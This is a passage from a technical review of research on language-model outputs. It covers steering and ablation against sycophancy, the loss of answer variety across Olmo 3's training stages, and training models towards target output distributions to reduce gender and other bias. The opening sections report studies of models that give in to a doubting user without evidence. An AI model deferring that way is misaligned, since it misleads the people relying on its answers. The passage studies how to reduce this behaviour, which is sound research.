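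The first method was to subtract the vector after training, whenever the model runs. This reduced the trait, but strong steering also lowered the model's general knowledge scores. The second was to add the vector during training and stop adding it afterwards. Training changes the weights only as much as is needed to fit the data, so if the added vector already makes the model sycophantic enough to fit the examples, the weights change less towards producing sycophancy themselves. Without the added vector, the model was then less sycophantic than it would otherwise have been, and it kept more of its general knowledge than with subtraction.

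This method prevents a fault from forming rather than removing one, and it requires someone to know in advance which trait the data will encourage. It doesn't directly help with a model that is already sycophantic, but it shows that a direction can be useful even if nobody can cleanly delete what it represents.

### Is the component wrong, or the idea?

Buchan's negative result seems to be due mostly to a poor choice of component. The vector came from an early layer and contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so it was unlikely to isolate sycophancy. Genadi and colleagues chose individual heads and trained their classifiers specifically on giving in. Llama then gave in half as often and still corrected its mistakes about as often as before. Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate directions also suggest that there is a more specific component to remove.

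Buchan proposes running the dual-stance test on steering applied to individual heads, which could settle the matter. If the heads carry a distinction between the two kinds of agreement that gets blurred when their outputs are added together, the model should still agree with true statements. If the two kinds diverge only as the model writes its reply, steering heads at a single layer should fail in the same way as Buchan's vector.

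Removing even a well-chosen component would reduce deference whether the user is right or wrong, though deference is a fault only when the user is wrong. In Genadi and colleagues' test, the user expressed doubt without offering evidence, so a model lost nothing by ignoring it. The pruned models did lose something, because a credible source deserves more weight than a doubtful user. Removal therefore seems most promising against pressure that carries no information, and least promising where the model has to judge how much the other party knows.

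## Is there anything to remove when a model's outputs become too alike?

There may be something to remove, but the evidence so far is indirect. Many assistants give more varied answers when the prompt lacks the usual chat formatting, and steering can also make a model's answers more varied. Neither result shows that a model recovers the answers it lost in training.

When a model's answers become too alike, good answers it used to give have become very unlikely. Removing part of the model can bring them back if training added a separable part that favours one answer, as in the earlier example. But training may instead have changed the weights that made the other answers likely. Removing a part can't undo that, because only the base model still has the old probabilities.

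### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss through Olmo 3, whose developers published the model at every stage of its training. They compared 13 versions, each with 7 billion parameters. Seven were the base model, three stages of the Think line (which reasons in writing before it answers) and three stages of the Instruct line (which answers directly). The other six were trained directly from the base model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

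The 15 tasks included summaries, maths, programming, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt, deleted any written reasoning, and measured the average distance in meaning between the answers. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each stage.

| | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
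|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | – | – | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The effective number of answers fell on average from about 3.4 to about 1.8, but the size of the fall differed greatly between tasks. For stories, the number fell from 6.9 to 2.6. For school maths problems, it fell from 2.1 to 1.3 in the Think line, so 16 attempts at a problem gave nearly the same answer each time.

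The Think line lost most of its variety in the first stage, when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples written by two other models. The Instruct line, whose examples came from more sources, lost less variety at that stage and more during preference training. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects when variety disappears. That is plausible, but they compared only two lines, which differ in several other ways.

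The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had only 38% of its variety left, and further fine-tuning raised this to 62%, so more training can restore variety. Nobody knows whether the same answers came back, because the study measured how far apart the answers were, not which answers they were.

The 93% for reinforcement learning alone probably partly reflects how little training changed those six models. They solved 50 to 61% of the school maths problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. A language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's about half the time. It preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time.

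The Think line lost 78% of its variety on questions about contested values, so it may give only one perspective where people disagree. But in a separate test, its answers to the same question contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different views or was just inconsistent.

### Fewer wrong answers and fewer kinds of right answer

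Some of the lost variety isn't worth restoring because it came from wrong answers. A model that solves a problem correctly 16 times will give less varied answers than one that makes eight different mistakes. To separate this loss from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on tasks with checkable answers, both over all the answers and over only the correct ones.

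On the school maths problems, the average distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model, a drop of 0.121. The average distance between correct answers fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. So about 70% of the overall drop came from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest came from the model making fewer mistakes.

The same calculation gives about 95% for a test of following precise instructions and about 65% for a set of short programming tasks. The shares in the paper's own summary are lower, at 57 to 64% for maths, 83% for instructions and 38% for programming, but they are in the same order. On a second set of programming tasks, less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct programs, and the rest was among incorrect ones.

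This makes the base model's distribution a poor target. A component whose removal restored that distribution exactly would bring back the mistakes as well.

Variety among answers has practical value. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each maths problem raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%. The Think model gained only 0.4 points, because its answers were nearly identical. On questions built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer usually lowered accuracy, because the models kept repeating the misconception.

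### Why training concentrates answers

Supervised fine-tuning narrows a model's answers because the model learns to imitate its examples. If two teachers wrote all the examples, the model learns the range of answers those two teachers give.

For reinforcement learning, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what perfect training would produce. Each output y earns a reward R(y). Developers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure that Shan and Mueller used to score bias. The best possible solution gives output y a probability proportional to

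p(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

where p(y) is its probability in the reference model. So the ratio between the new probabilities of two outputs is

(p(y₁) / p(y₂)) · exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

A small difference in reward therefore becomes an enormous difference in probability when β is small. Suppose two outputs start out equally likely, and one has a reward 0.1 higher. With β at 0.001, a common setting, that output becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

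A stronger penalty doesn't always preserve variety either. In one of the paper's examples, two good outputs have rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the first is about 6.7 times as likely in the reference model. They become equally likely only when the penalty's strength, β, is about 0.13. With a larger β, the first output remains more likely. With β at 0.01, the second becomes about ten billion times as likely as the first.

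If two outputs earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a maths problem usually do, the exponential term equals 1 and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Training removes the wrong answers, but a correct method that was 15 times as common as another remains 15 times as common, however weak the penalty.

The Olmo models trained with reinforcement learning alone fit this pattern. On the school maths problems, the distance between their correct answers ranged from 0.110 to 0.137, close to the base model's 0.135. But Olmo 3's training used no KL penalty, so the formula doesn't strictly apply to them.

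Karouzos and colleagues suggest that dropping the KL penalty could help preserve variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, because it attributes the pressure towards less varied outputs to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. Results from Olmo 3 are inconclusive, since reinforcement learning without a penalty raised variety by 4 points in the Think line and lowered it by 5 in the Instruct line.

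In the formula, training multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends on the reward. Dividing by that factor would restore the old distribution, but the network may have no part whose removal would do the same. The formula describes the probabilities of whole outputs, not how the network computes them, and the trained weights can produce the product without any part that computes the factor separately. The formula also covers only reinforcement learning with a penalty, whereas the Think line lost most of its variety while imitating examples.

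### Is the loss fixed in the weights?

Karouzos and colleagues suppressed the Think model's written reasoning by starting each reply with an empty reasoning section. On most tasks, the answers stayed about as uniform as before. They were often less accurate, and accuracy on the school maths problems fell from 93% to 75%. The researchers conclude that the loss of variety lies in the weights and that changing how the model runs is not enough to undo it.

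The three summarising tasks don't fit this conclusion. On summaries of Reddit posts, variety doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. But the share of summaries that a judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 38% to 12.5%. The rise in variety might not be a recovery, because bad summaries may differ from one another more than good ones do.

The conclusion is also broader than the test. The researchers removed the reasoning text, which the model writes, rather than a component inside the model. They did not ablate a neuron, an attention head or a direction, or steer the model, and they checked the effect of temperature only on the base model. So a removable component could still be causing most of the concentration.

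### Leaving out the chat template

Removing the chat template at inference makes a model's answers more varied. The template wraps a user's request in markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five assistants the same instructions with the full template and with none, without changing the weights. Across nine tasks, answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons.

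Removing the template from Llama-3-8B-Instruct's prompts doubled the average distance between continuations of the same short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. The entropy of the book titles it recommended rose from 1.49 to 4.03. If those scores use natural logarithms, that is like going from about 4 equally common titles to about 56. In another example, a model's 1,024 news headlines were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but covered sport, health and politics without it.

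Yun and colleagues then tested altered versions of the template. Replacing the special markers with meaningless ones in the same layout made the answers only slightly more varied. Keeping just the plain words "user" and "assistant" helped more, but the answers were most varied when the prompt contained only the instruction. Asking the model to be creative while keeping the template usually restored only part of the lost variety.

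Leaving out the template can make answers worse. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers fine-tuned with a template, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 39% to 24% without the template, and success at following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Scores on a broad knowledge test hardly changed, and programming scores improved.

Some of this drop in performance may come from using the model in a format it didn't see in training. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the same model without a template, it did better at maths than the version trained and used with one (44% against 39%). Its answers were also more varied on eight of the nine tasks.

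These results weaken the claim that nobody can recover variety at inference. They suggest that the same weights can produce a wider or a narrower range of answers, and that the template triggers the narrower one. But Yun and colleagues did not compare their assistants' variety with that of the original base models, so it is unclear how much of the lost variety they recovered, or whether the extra answers were ones that training had suppressed.

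### Why a higher temperature doesn't bring the answers back

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities but never changes their order. Suppose a base model gives a good answer A 50% of the time, an equally good answer B 45% of the time, and a mistake 5% of the time. The examples used in fine-tuning never include B but occasionally include the mistake. After fine-tuning, the model gives A 98% of the time, the mistake 1.99% and B 0.01%, so at any higher temperature it would still make the mistake more often than it gives B.

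Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 changes these figures to about 87%, 12% and 0.9%. The answers are more varied, but most of the added variety comes from the mistake. B used to be nine times as common as the mistake, but no temperature can make it more common than the mistake again, because the probabilities no longer contain the information that B was a good answer.

The temperature applies to each token separately, so raising it makes long answers more likely to contain a mistake. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a bad token from 0.1% to 0.5%, the chance that a 200-token answer contains none falls from 82% to 37%. Yet the choices that make two stories different, such as the setting or the main character, may depend on only a few early tokens. Yun and colleagues found that the template lowers entropy early in the answer. Raising the temperature to vary those early choices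 also makes every later token more random.

They also found that a higher temperature increased variety much less with a template than without one. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's variety was only 11% lower at a temperature of 0.6 than at its recommended settings. The Think line lost 62% of its variety in its first stage, so the low temperature in their experiment can't explain the collapse.

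Adding random noise to the activations has a similar limitation, because nothing directs the noise towards the answers that training suppressed. The noise may instead move probability to answers that are already fairly likely under the trained model, or it may produce nonsense.

### Steering answers away from each other

Steering normally pushes every answer in the same direction, which is an odd way to make answers differ. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, instead push several answers apart as the model writes them:

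1. The model starts several answers to the same prompt at once.
2. At each token, the method collects the outputs of the attention heads in one layer, which gives one activation for each answer.
3. It computes a steering vector for each answer. The vectors must all have the same length and be at right angles to one another. Mathematicians call the set of all such arrangements a Stiefel manifold.
4. It chooses vectors that make the steered activations span as large a volume as possible.
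5. It adds each vector to its own answer's activation, and the model continues to the next token.

Volume measures how different the activations are. Two activations of length 1 that point 10 degrees apart span a parallelogram with an area of 0.17, while two at right angles span an area of 1. Finding the best vectors exactly at every token would take too long, so the method starts from random directions at right angles to the current activations and improves them in a single step. This adds at most about two seconds per question.

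Zhu and colleagues compared their steering method with ordinary sampling in small models of up to 3 billion parameters. In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 20 tests for each of a set of computer programs. At a temperature of 1, the 20 tests together covered 60% of a program's lines with ordinary sampling and 91% with steering.

Most of this gain seems to come from better individual tests rather than from variety. The share of tests with valid syntax rose from 18% to 72%, and the benchmark's score for a single test rose from 57% to 82%. So about 25 of the 31 points were gained with just one test per program, and only about 6 came from differences between tests.

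In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-3B proposed research ideas, and another model scored their number and variety out of 10. At a temperature of 0.2, steering raised the score from 2.7 to 5.1, while ratings for originality, feasibility and clarity hardly changed. Raising the temperature to 1 without steering increased the score slightly more, to 5.4, and adding steering at that temperature raised it only to 5.8.

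### Variety as a side effect of steering

Steering can increase variety even when nobody designed the vector for that purpose. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) used four models to write training examples for text classifiers in 11 languages, including Slovak and Amharic. They steered the models with one of two kinds of vector. The first pointed towards the target language. The second pointed from back-translated text (text machine-translated into another language and then back again) towards human-written text.

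When the prompt included no examples, steering generally made the data more varied, especially in early layers and smaller models. Gemma-2-27B was the main exception. When the prompt included examples, variety in meaning rose in 16 of 24 combinations of model, vector and layer. The largest rise (57%) and the largest fall (45%) were both in Llama-3.1-8B, with different vectors at different layers.

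Some of the increase in variety may come from damage to the text. A language model acting as judge usually rated the steered text slightly lower. Steering with the language vector in an early layer of Llama-3.1-70B had the worst effect, lowering ratings for fluency, language and fit to the label by about 10%. With examples in the prompt, the same setting raised variety in meaning by 44% but lowered variety in wording by 30%.

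But classifiers trained on the steered data usually performed better, which suggests the extra variety wasn't only noise. Cegin and colleagues used a validation set to choose the steering strength separately for each case. Improvements were less common when they used one strength for each model, vector and layer.

### The experiment that is missing

Karouzos, Yun, Zhu, Cegin and their colleagues changed prompts or added vectors. None of them ablated or pruned an internal component and then measured how varied the answers became, so their results don't show whether removing one would make answers more varied. The closest evidence is Shan and Mueller's feature ablation, which spread out a model's race labels but concentrated its education labels.

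To look for a removable component, researchers could average a model's activations on the same instructions with and without the chat template, and subtract one average from the other. They could then ablate the resulting direction while leaving the template in the prompt. If the answers became about as varied as they are without the template, that would be good evidence that a removable component makes them less varied. The same direction might also help the model follow instructions, so the test would have to measure the quality of the answers too.

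Even if ablation increased variety, the lost answers might not have returned. To find out, researchers would need to sample the base model, identify good answers that the assistant now almost never gives, and check whether ablation makes those answers likely again. Olmo 3 would suit this test because its base model and every later stage are public.

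## Do methods that target the output distribution itself do better?

Methods that target the output distribution usually come closer to a chosen number than removal does, at least on prompts that resemble the training prompts. In one of the best cases, fine-tuning moved the share of women in a model's answers about occupations from 31 percentage points away from an equal split to about 5 points away. But the same approach hardly changed the gender of characters in stories, and no study seems to compare it with removal on the same task.

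These methods start from the numbers someone wants, so they don't depend on finding the part of the network that causes the fault.

### The closest distribution that meets the target

Khalifa and colleagues first describe the ideal distribution mathematically, then train a model to imitate it. To describe it, someone chooses one or more features φ(x), each a number computed from a text x, and the average that each feature should have. Many distributions have those averages. The method picks the one closest to the original model in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that the new model keeps as much as possible of the original's fluency. A theorem guarantees that there is only one such distribution. If no target is as extreme as 0% or 100%, its probabilities are proportional to

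a(x) · exp(λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) + …)

where a(x) is the original probability of the text and each λ is a weight. To find the weights, the researchers sample many texts from the original model and adjust the λs until the reweighted averages match the targets.

Suppose a model writes 7% of its biographies about women and the target is 50%. Let φ be 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other. The new share of women is

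0.07e^λ / (0.07e^λ + 0.93)

This equals 0.5 when e^λ = 0.93/0.07, or about 13.3, so λ is about 2.59. Once the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, each biography of a woman is 7.1 times as likely as before, and each of the others is 0.54 times as likely. The ratio between the probabilities of any two biographies of women stays the same.

The formula matches the one for reinforcement learning with a penalty, except that λφ replaces the reward divided by β. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets the reward and the penalty and accepts whatever shares result, whereas here the target determines the weight λ.

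### How close the trained models came

The formula gives the relative probabilities of whole texts, but a language model writes one token at a time. Khalifa and colleagues therefore trained a new model on texts from a sampling model, giving more weight to those that were more likely under the ideal distribution than under the sampling model. Whenever the new model got closer to the ideal distribution, it replaced the sampling model.

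One test started from a version of GPT-2 that wrote 7.4% of its biographies about women. Training raised this to 36.7%, about two thirds of the way to 50%. Another test had targets for four professions at once. The share of biographies about science rose from 1.5% to 20.1% and the share about art from 10.9% to 31.6%, both with a target of 40%. Sport fell from 19.5% to 11.9%, close to its target of 10%, and business was already near its target.

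The increases probably fell short because a model learns little about texts it rarely samples. *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) found a similar limit in simulations where the goal was to halve the probability of a rare outcome. Training removed 80 to 90% of the error when the outcome originally occurred 1% of the time, but only about half when it occurred 0.1% of the time.

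Smith and colleagues also updated the method for a modern assistant, Gemma-2-9B. When the model wrote children's stories that began "Once upon a time there was a lawyer", 18% of the lawyers were women. The researchers scored each story −1 for a male character, 1 for a female one and 0 if the gender was unclear, then trained the model towards an average of 0 for each of eight professions. One version of the training penalises the squared distance from the target and any drift from the original model. It left less than a third as much imbalance as Khalifa's method, but moved the model further from the original. Asking for equal numbers in the prompt had helped, but left a substantial imbalance.

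A model would reach an average of 0 if it wrote equal numbers of men and women, but also if it never revealed a character's gender, so anyone who sets a target has to check what else would meet it.

### Matching target shares by occupation

In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to match target shares over many separate requests. They used 39 occupations in the UK and the US. The targets were equal shares for race and sentiment, and either equal shares or official statistics for gender.

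The method makes the model sample the attribute before it writes anything. It assigns a marker token to each option, such as one for male and one for female. One part of the training makes the markers' probabilities match the target, and another teaches the model to write text that fits the marker.

The table shows the average difference between actual and target shares over all the sets of targets, so 0.10 means 10 percentage points.

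| Model | Untrained | Target stated in prompt | Ordinary fine-tuning | Preference training | Jiang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.267 | 0.311 | 0.135 | 0.333 | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.238 | 0.247 | 0.102 | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.222 | 0.250 | 0.131 | 0.324 | 0.116 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.280 | 0.319 | 0.142 | 0.307 | 0.103 |

After standard preference training, all four models missed equal gender targets by 50 points, because they gave the same gender every time for a given occupation. Preference training pushes a model towards a single best answer, but no single answer is best when half the answers should be female.

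When the target was an equal gender split, Jiang and colleagues' method reduced the error by 68 to 85%. For Qwen2.5-7B and UK occupations, the error fell from 31 points to 4.6. That is close to the best possible score, because with 100 answers per occupation, even a fair coin would miss an equal split by about 4 points on average.

The results also transferred fairly well. Models trained only on UK occupations were 5 to 13 points away from an equal split on US occupations, compared with 27 to 36 points for untrained models. For the two Llama models, though, ordinary fine-tuning transferred better.

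These successes came from direct questions such as "What is the gender of the nurse?", which few people would ask. When the models wrote stories about a day in someone's working life, the error for gender hardly changed. In Qwen2.5-7B it stayed between 26 and 38 points. The error for sentiment did fall, for example from 30 to 13 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that associations between gender and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Smith and colleagues reduced the imbalance in stories by training on the gender of the character in each finished story.

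A simpler option is for a program to toss a coin to decide whether to ask the model for a story about a male or a female nurse. Jiang and colleagues did not test this. It would need no training, but it works only when someone knows in advance which attribute to vary.

Their training had little effect on maths or truthfulness scores. They also report no loss of general knowledge, but the test they used could hardly have shown one, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 27% on it before training and guessing gets about 25%.

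### Rewarding a group of answers

Telling a model the target shares often fails because the model can't see its answers to other requests, so it would have to randomise accurately each time. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) told a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that a coin lands heads 0.5% of the time and asked for one toss. The model gave "heads" a probability of 67.8%. Across their tests, the best method that didn't involve training removed only 19% of the error.

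Reinforcement learning normally scores each answer separately, but neither "heads" nor "tails" is a wrong answer. Arabi and colleagues instead sample a group of answers to the same prompt and reward each one by

2 × (target share of that answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose heads should come up half the time, but 8 of 10 answers are heads. For each heads answer, 7 of the other 9 answers are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.50 − 0.78), or −0.56. For each tails answer, 1 of the other 9 is also tails, so the reward is 2 × (0.50 − 0.11), or +0.78. Training therefore makes tails more likely.

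This took one to three hours on a GPU and largely preserved the model's general abilities. The probability of heads for the biased coin fell to 4.1%, a big improvement but still eight times the target.

Other methods reward variety without specifying a distribution. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes sampling a pool of answers and setting a minimum quality score. The most unusual answer above the minimum becomes the preferred example, and the least unusual one below it becomes the rejected example. Standard preference training then uses these pairs. This should raise variety without rewarding nonsense, but the method doesn't specify how much variety is enough. That matters because some models are more varied than the target on some datasets, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports. The paper finds that ordinary fine-tuning can raise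 or lower variety towards the target.

### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

Verbalized sampling needs no training. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for five and the probability of each, and a program can then draw one according to those probabilities. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposed the method as a way around the loss of variety, which the paper attributes partly to human raters who prefer familiar text. In the paper's creative writing experiments, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct prompting did.

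Much of this gain may come from asking for a list, since the model can see its earlier answers and avoid repeating them. Troshin and Fokkens (2025) found in *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* that requesting several answers in one pass, without probabilities, gave more variety at similar quality. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares lists with and without probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8% of the possibilities when it also gave probabilities and 92.4% when it just listed answers. GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without.

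The stated probabilities may also be unreliable. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews research in which models were often overconfident, and asking for a full set of probabilities improved accuracy on some tasks but reduced it on others. Even accurate probabilities might not be the ones someone wants. Zhang and colleagues checked their probabilities against how often each answer appears in a body of text. If 7% of the biographies in that text are about women, a model that matches it perfectly will write 7% of its biographies about women.

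### Separate thresholds for each group

For yes/no decisions, the simplest correction is to keep the model unchanged and use a different cutoff for each group. Suppose a model rates job applicants out of 100 and scores one group 4 points lower than equally qualified people in another. An employer could interview people who score above 66 in the first group and above 70 in the second. This requires only the scores and each applicant's group, and it can satisfy whichever of the conflicting fairness criteria the employer chooses.

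The difficulty is that in the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A language model's rating of an applicant could well count as such a test. Erasure may be easier to defend legally because it applies one rule to everybody and doesn't require the employer to know anyone's group.

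### Targets met on average and missed within subgroups

Distributional control can meet its target exactly and still leave large imbalances. In the biographies example, suppose half are about athletes and half about artists, and women are 2% of the athletes and 12% of the artists. The weight of 13.3 still brings the overall share of women to 50%. But women now make up 21% of the athletes and 64% of the artists, and the share of biographies about athletes has fallen from half to a third.

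The remedy is to set a separate target for each profession, but the number of targets multiplies as people add race, age or nationality. A target for how often women appear also doesn't cover how the model portrays them.

Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, trained models to match the real share of women in American professions and tested them on professions left out of training. In BERT, the overall error fell by 67%, but the error for mostly female professions did not fall. Smith and colleagues tested six professions outside their training set, and outputs became more balanced for four and less balanced for two.

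### The same points for removal and its alternatives

| | Removal | Training towards a target | Asking for several answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must specify | A component or an attribute | A measurable feature and its target | The number of answers |
| What determines the result | Whatever the rest of the network does | The chosen target | The model's own answers and probabilities |
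| Transfer to new contexts | Good for some erased directions, worse for pruned neurons | Good on average, with exceptions | No fitting to a context, but results vary by model |
| Cost | Access to the network, and often little or no training | Access to the weights, and about 1 to 6 GPU-hours in two experiments | More text for each request |
| Main side effects | Lost abilities or changed acceptance rates | Shifts in shares that nobody set a target for | Answers that depend on one another |

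Another drawback of training towards a target distribution has been its complexity. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) released the *disco* software toolkit because complicated code had discouraged people from using distributional control.

Methods that target the output distribution require a developer to choose the target, which can be difficult. Women are 21% of software developers in the US, and one untrained model in Jiang and colleagues' tests gave 8%. A target of 21% would be accurate but may reinforce the imbalance, while 50% would be misleading in a question about the workforce. Removal avoids this choice but still produces some distribution, which nobody chooses, as with the share of Black patients in Ahsan and Wallace's ablation.

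Removal has an advantage when nobody can list the relevant outputs in advance. Karvonen and Marks's edit closed hiring gaps on résumés that weren't used to compute it. None of the training experiments described here tried to close a gap between paired applicants or reduce sycophancy, so their success with shares may not extend to these problems.

### The nearest thing to a direct comparison

Shrestha and Srinivasan compared their training with AttenD, an earlier method that retrains attention heads to treat words such as "he" and "she" equally. In three BERT-type models with a target of equal shares, both methods removed at least about 96% of the measured bias. But the models' error in predicting ordinary text rose at least elevenfold with AttenD, and by at most 15% with training towards the target. This is evidence against one way of changing attention heads, but AttenD retrains the heads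 rather than removing them.

Shan and Mueller used ablations, and Jiang and colleagues used training, to try to equalise the genders that a model assigns to occupations. The ablations barely reduced gender bias, whereas the training removed most of it. But the two studies used different models, prompts and measures, so the size of the gap between their results is unreliable.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) tests verbalized sampling together with an internal change that replaces some of an assistant's layers with the same layers from its base model. With the same verbalized-sampling prompt, the altered models gave more varied answers than the original assistants in all three model families, and most of their answers were still correct. The two approaches can therefore work together. But this internal change restores old weights instead of removing a component, so it could bring back answers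 that removal alone could not.
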